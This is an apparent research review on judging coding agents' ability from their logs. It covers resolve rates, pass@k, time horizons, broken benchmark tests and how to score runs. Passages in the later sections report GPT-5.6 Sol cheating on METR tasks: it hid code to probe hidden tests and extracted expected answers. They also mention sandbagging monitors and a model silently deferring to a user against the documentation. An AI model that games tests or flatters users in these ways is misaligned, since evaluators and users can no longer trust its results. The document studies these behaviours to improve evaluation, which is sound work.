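| Behaviour | Correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Steps before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Share of the first ten steps spent editing | −0.78 |
| Share of all steps spent on validation | +0.50 |

Task difficulty cannot explain these correlations, because the agents worked on almost the same tasks. But the models differ in many other ways. GPT-4 tended to edit immediately, while Claude Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first. GPT-4 is also a much older model, so making it read for longer might not help it much. There are also exceptions, such as the scaffold Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which resolved 78.5% of the tasks while using 0.1% of its steps for validation.

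Mehtiyev and Assunção examined six agents more closely and found that these habits hardly changed with the size of the fix. They suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start editing too early. *Continue or Restart?* casts doubt on this, since its predictors also counted early edits and still could not distinguish good from bad attempts on the same task. An early edit may therefore help identify a weak agent without helping to predict which of its runs will fail.

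The length of a run can be a poor guide to an agent's competence. Two SWE-agent runs on the task django-15863 took 37 and 36 actions. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit to the source code, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 found the right file but made edits with 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

Weak agents can also produce short logs. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes for a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes for a Claude Haiku model. Haiku never ran out of time, but 74.9% of its attempts ended no better than the baseline.

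### When repetition matters

Repetition also depends on task difficulty. Search loops, for example, were about twice as common on hard tasks. Agents can also succeed without a clean log. Most successful runs in *Failure as a Process* contained an error, and in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical programs, 51% of successful runs contained a detour or a loop.

It helps to separate repetition that loses ground from repetition that merely takes time. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measure how far the code is from a correct patch after each step:

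*D*(*t*) = 1 − the share of the nearest known correct patch that the code reproduces at step *t*

backtracking at *t* = *D*(*t*) − the lowest value of *D* so far

Suppose a correct patch has four changed lines. An agent that has written three of them is at a distance of 0.25 from the patch. If it then deletes two while trying another idea, the distance rises to 0.75 and the backtracking is 0.50. An agent that reruns the same test five times has no backtracking, because the code has not changed. The measure works only after the fact and needs a collection of correct patches. An agent building a valid fix unlike any in the collection may appear to make no progress.

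### Rules for comparing agents

Comparing agents on the same tasks is more reliable than matching different tasks by the size of their fixes. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 agents failed the same 12 tasks, even though each reference patch changed at most ten lines in one file and human reviewers had estimated that each task would take under an hour. In one of these tasks, the graphics library matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time it saved and reloaded the figure. The best agent edited four display files to try to prevent this, while the developers' three-line fix saved the original resolution. Some of the 12 tasks may also have unfair hidden tests, given the flaws OpenAI found in its audit of Verified.

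**Each task needs several runs.** An agent that solves a task in one run out of ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all of eight runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small agent failed 83 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions then made another eight runs per task and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The study did not count this as an improvement, because the original agent could have produced the same few successes with more attempts.

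An agent often both succeeds and fails at the same task, even in a few runs. In *ScienceIDE*, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within three attempts, and in Lee's data 22.5% did. These shares also depend on the number of runs. If each run succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of both outcomes in *r* runs is 1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ. For a task with a 90% success rate, that is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten, so studies that use different numbers of runs can report different consistency for the same agent.

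Log lengths should be compared between runs that had the same limits and environment. A limit can cause long runs to fail, because a run that needs 60 steps cannot succeed in 50. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits of Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by roughly 5–10%. They also found that the public environments for SWE-bench Pro contained later versions of the code in their git history, which raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. An agent that copied a fix from that history could have a short, tidy log.

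**A comparison of agents should vary either the model or the scaffold, but not both.** In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the gap between scaffolds using the same Claude model shrank from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5, and they conclude that the model matters most. But Srinivasan and colleagues found a 14-point gap between scaffolds using Qwen3.5-122B on 7,102 shared tasks. SWE-agent succeeded in 47.3% of attempts and OpenHands in 33.2%.

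When two agents solve the same tasks about equally often under these conditions, log length is a fair way to compare their efficiency. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 came close to meeting this requirement in OpenCode, with nearly equal resolve rates from one run per task. GLM-5's longer logs are evidence that it worked more slowly, but not that it was less likely to solve the task.

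## What can a log prove about an agent's ability?

A log records what one agent did on one occasion. A statement about ability goes further, and it can make any of three claims:

- **Single success:** the agent has done this task once.
- **Reliability:** the agent does tasks of this kind at a stated rate, under stated conditions.
- **Inability:** the agent cannot do this task.

### What each claim needs

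If the code does what the task asked and the agent did not copy the answer, one run can establish that the agent succeeded once, even if it fails in later runs.

Reliability needs repeated runs. Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, a success rate of 30%. Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With *n* recorded runs and *c* successes, the estimate is:

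pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. In the example, pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%, while the chance that all three attempts succeed is 1/120, under 1%. Pass@3 is relevant only to a user who can tell which attempt is correct. The success rate is more relevant to someone who has to accept the first patch.

An average over many tasks can also hide how predictable an agent is, as two invented agents show:

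| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | All five attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves half the tasks and never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The gap between "sometimes" and "reliably" is large in practice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran each agent about eight times per task for the evaluation organisation METR. They estimated each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes at a chosen success rate, by fitting this curve:

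*p*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

In this formula, *t* is the time that people need for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points implies a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks, so it would still be wrong to say that the agent cannot do them.

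The hardest claim to support is that an agent cannot do a task, because failures only put an upper limit on its success rate. If all *n* independent runs fail, the 95% upper confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, 64.8% of failures were on targets that the same system had failed in all three of its runs. That suggests stable weaknesses, but a system with a low but nonzero success rate on a target could also fail all three runs.

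More runs don't help if something outside the model causes every failure. Before claiming that a model can't do a task, researchers have to rule out faults in the set-up and weak elicitation, which means prompts, tools or budgets that fail to bring out what the model can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate, for example, was 19% in one scaffold and 40% in another. A model might also fail on purpose, and a progress report by METR (2026) mentions automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

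### A time limit the prompt did not mention

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines a model that seemed worse than its predecessor. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the newer GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% and GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4% in the same scaffold. When Transluce ran the benchmark itself, the gap was 11.4 percentage points.

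Transluce used its log-analysis tool, Docent, to compare GPT-5.1 Codex with GPT-5 Codex, pairing each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task. A language model explained each failure, and Transluce then checked the resulting explanation against the recorded data. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The benchmark's prompt never mentioned a time limit. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long processes such as training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password. GPT-5 Codex more often made engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing it. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points.

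Transluce concludes that the regression probably comes from timeouts rather than performance. The timeout counts are solid evidence because they don't depend on a language model's judgement. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence because dropping the timed-out tasks changes which tasks are compared. The invented counts below resemble the published figures and assume that every timed-out run fails.

| Tasks | Number | Faster agent solves | Slower agent solves |
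|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent times out | 51 | 30 | 34 |
| Only the slower agent times out | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Both agents time out | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| **All tasks** | **100** | **45** | **34** |

The faster agent leads by 11 points overall, but the slower agent leads by 8 on the 51 tasks in the first row. Keeping only those tasks excludes the slower agent's typical failure, running out of time, but still counts the faster agent's typical failure, corrupting files. It also discards 15 tasks that the faster agent solved. To catch up, the slower agent would need to solve at least 11 of the 20 tasks in the second row when given more time, and the filtered comparison doesn't show whether it would.

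Speed may also be part of the ability being tested. An agent that starts an hours-long password search when a quicker method exists has made a poor engineering decision, even if nobody mentioned a deadline. But an agent can't plan around a time limit it doesn't know about.

Rerunning the tasks with the time limit stated in the prompt, and again with more time for both models, would help separate these explanations. If stating the limit closed the gap, the newer model mainly hadn't known about it. If only the extra time closed the gap, the newer model was slower but able to do the work. Without these reruns, the logs show that GPT-5.1 Codex solved fewer tasks within the limit, but not that it was unable to solve the ones it failed or that it was the better engineer.

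### Successes that should not count in full

An agent can pass a task without fully solving it if the hidden tests check too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that several of the trajectory studies use. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by Codex agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The first review found tests that accept incomplete fixes in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the second found them in 9.4%.

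OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

Agents can also pass by cheating. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs:

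| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs where the model cheated left no data for several informative long tasks, the same selection problem as in the Terminal-Bench case. Counting those runs as failures is reasonable for a score, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

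A remembered solution is harder to detect. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found remembered fixes in three models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model across 15 turns per task, trying different prompts to draw out details. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

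These tests show that a model has memorised a fix, but not that it used that memory in a particular run. Even the possibility that it did weakens a claim about ability, because a remembered fix, though correct, is poor evidence that the agent could repair a similar bug it had never seen.

#### Lucky passes

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo and colleagues scored 1,136 successful runs from 0 to 100 on how soundly the agent reached a correct patch. The runs came from eight models using OpenHands on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score combines how much of a known successful route the run covered, whether it moved forward from reading to editing to testing, and several similar measures. Each run also gets ten points for passing. The researchers classed 20.2% of the runs as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% (122 runs) as "lucky passes", which scored below 47.

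| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts with much wasted work |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that passes the tests |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A short run with no testing |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | An approach unlike the known solutions |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused run |

Only the 41 incomplete implementations (3.6% of successful runs) suggest that the success itself may be invalid. In the other types, the patch may be entirely correct. The software assigned the types partly from how much of the known solutions a run covered, so confirming that these 41 fixes are incomplete would require stronger tests.

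An agent that passes by brute force may still be unreliable, since a different sequence of guesses might not have reached the fix. Rerunning the same agent on the same task can show whether it fails more often after lucky passes than after solid ones. The success rate across those runs is also better evidence of reliability than any judgement about how lucky one of them looked.

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky. The differences partly reflect the tasks, because ten tasks produced 63.1% of all lucky passes.

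#### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR (2026) asked whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are good enough for a real project. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them.

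METR used that 68% as the baseline. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 points below their test scores. An earlier comparison by METR (2025), on a small set of real tasks, found that an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

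Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A rejection for style is evidence against an agent's ability to write code that is ready to merge, but not against its ability to fix the bug. METR explicitly does not treat the result as a limit on capability, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, which human contributors normally get.

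### Failures that should not count

The February audit also found the opposite problem, tests that can reject correct solutions. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers examined, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description did not mention. One task with undescribed behaviour is sympy-18199, where the developers' change fixed three separate problems in one function of a mathematics library. The task description covers only one, but the hidden tests check all three, so an agent that does exactly what the description asks will fail.

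In total, 82 of the 138 audited tasks had flaws. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, that is 16% of the full benchmark, well above an earlier estimate of 5–10% by the research organisation Epoch AI. A strong model had often failed the audited tasks, and people are most likely to conclude from such failures that agents cannot do something. When the audit appeared, the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved.

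METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task (3.7%). This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because METR's sample did not focus on tasks that strong models kept failing, and it is small enough that the true share could be as high as 19%. OpenAI also looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether particular rejected patches were correct, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be a bad fix.

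Newer benchmarks also contain flawed tasks. The SWE-bench Pro audit found overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. In a separate check, a model re-ran failures from BOBA-Bench and attributed 17% of them to the benchmark. The environment can also cause false failures. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version.

### How failures have changed since 2023

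Even with a sound benchmark, conclusions about what agents get wrong go out of date. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by two models, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and o1 from December 2024:

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
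| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Failed runs examined** | **31** | **32** |

The share of failures attributed to repeating failed actions fell from 39% to 6%, which fits the researchers' view that newer models adapt better to mistakes. The rise in early abandonment is harder to interpret. As Kwa and colleagues point out, o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The table also gives shares of failures, not of all runs. If GPT-4 had failed 80 of 100 tasks and o1 had failed 40, each would have abandoned about 20 tasks early, even though the share doubled.

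Later studies use different tasks and categories, so their results cannot simply be added to the table, but they suggest that both problems persist. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review from July 2026, describes agents that still repeat failed tool calls and reread files in long runs. Kimi K2.5 also repeated calls in ImpasseBench. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still stop too early, but on requests far larger than most of the tasks o1 faced. Cheating, which has no row in the 2025 table, is now frequent enough to make METR's measurement unreliable.

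Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled when a task gave no clear feedback. That seems to remain true of more capable agents. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on work that a program can check but were weaker on work that needed judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Compile-and-debug logs come almost entirely from work that a program can check, so they are weak evidence of an agent's ability at other work.

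### The case for judging by outcomes alone

Logs are easy to misread, so one could argue for scoring only the result. Hidden tests can be wrong, but researchers can correct a faulty test once and regrade every saved patch. To assess process, they have to judge each log separately, and neither people nor models are good at finding the step that decided whether a run succeeded.

Process scores can also penalise good work. One part of the AgentLens score, called coherence, is essentially:

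coherence = *F* / (*F* + *B*) × (1 − *r* / *T*)

Here *F* is the number of forward moves between phases (such as from reading to editing), *B* the number of backward moves, *r* the number of blind retries and *T* the total number of transitions. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and one blind retry in ten transitions scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. But going back from testing to reading counts as a backward move, even though it is often the right response to an unexpected test failure. An agent that tests early and learns from the result can therefore score lower than one that tests once at the end.

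Unfamiliar methods are at particular risk of being classed as lucky, because the reference consists of routes that earlier agents took. Sahoo and colleagues describe some runs as "efficient-but-atypical", and their full score is meant to keep such runs out of the lucky group. Even so, 15 of the 122 passes classed as lucky, or about one in eight, lost credit for taking a valid but different route to a correct patch.

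Ranking models by process can be misleading too. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models, at 34.9%, but ranked third for the quality of its successful runs. A user who chose it over Claude Opus 4.6 for that reason would get less than half as many working patches. Sahoo and colleagues say the quality score complements the pass rate and does not replace it.

Outcomes are good evidence of how often an agent succeeds, but they aren't enough on their own. Only the log shows that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer, or that GPT-5.1 Codex was still installing packages when time ran out. A reasonable rule is to let the log change a verdict only when it contains evidence that the outcome is invalid, such as a copied answer or a test program that never started. Untidy work that ends in a correct patch should keep full credit for correctness, with its cost and risks reported separately.

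### From logs to a capability claim

The following procedure applies that rule.

1. Write down the claim before reading any logs. It should name the model version, scaffold, prompt, limits, type of task and success rate. The scaffold belongs in the claim because it can change behaviour as well as scores. When a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted, Parikh found that Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and all six in OpenCode.
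2. Draw tasks at random from the type that the claim covers, preferably tasks that are not public. When METR (2026) revised its pool of tasks, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.
3. Run each task several times with the same limits for every agent. Extra tasks do more to improve an average, while a claim about one particular task needs repeated runs of that task.
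4. Check the set-up. The reference patch should pass in the agent's environment, and an empty patch should fail. Engineers should compare the tests with the task description before they see any agent's work, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Pro.
5. Read a random sample of successes as well as failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects 3% of runs, a reader needs about 98 logs.
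6. Fix any fault and rerun all the agents on the affected tasks. Deleting the runs instead can bias the comparison.
7. If the claim is inability, try to prove it wrong with a clearer prompt, another scaffold and a larger budget.

More tasks in step 2 make the estimate more precise. With a resolve rate of 60% and one run per task, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 50 tasks and 4 points for 500.

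Developers often can't afford to run 500 tasks on every new version of an agent. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 31,779 published runs to look for smaller samples that give nearly the same result. Sampling separately from tasks that the agent had previously passed and failed cut the median error by 31–51% compared with random selection. Choosing the tasks whose earlier logs were most typical of each group worked even better. With 10% of the tasks, the median error was below 5% and the cost fell by about 90%. This method suits tracking one agent's resolve rate but is poor for finding rare failures, because it deliberately picks typical runs.

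A results report should give the raw score, the corrected score and the number of runs that each correction affected. If the score depends on a choice, as with METR's three treatments of cheating, the report should give the score under each option. Here is an invented example: "In November 2026, model X in scaffold Y, with a one-hour limit stated in the prompt, solved 62% of 200 randomly chosen C repair tasks, averaged over five runs each. Six tasks had faulty tests, so we corrected the tests and regraded all runs. Before the correction, the rate was 60%."

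A claim in this form also makes clear what evidence would overturn it:

| Claim | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Single success | The patch fails a fair test of the stated task, or the agent copied the answer |
| Reliability | New runs under the same conditions give a clearly different rate, or an audit finds enough invalid results to change it |
| Inability | One valid success by the same model, in any reasonable scaffold and within the stated limits |
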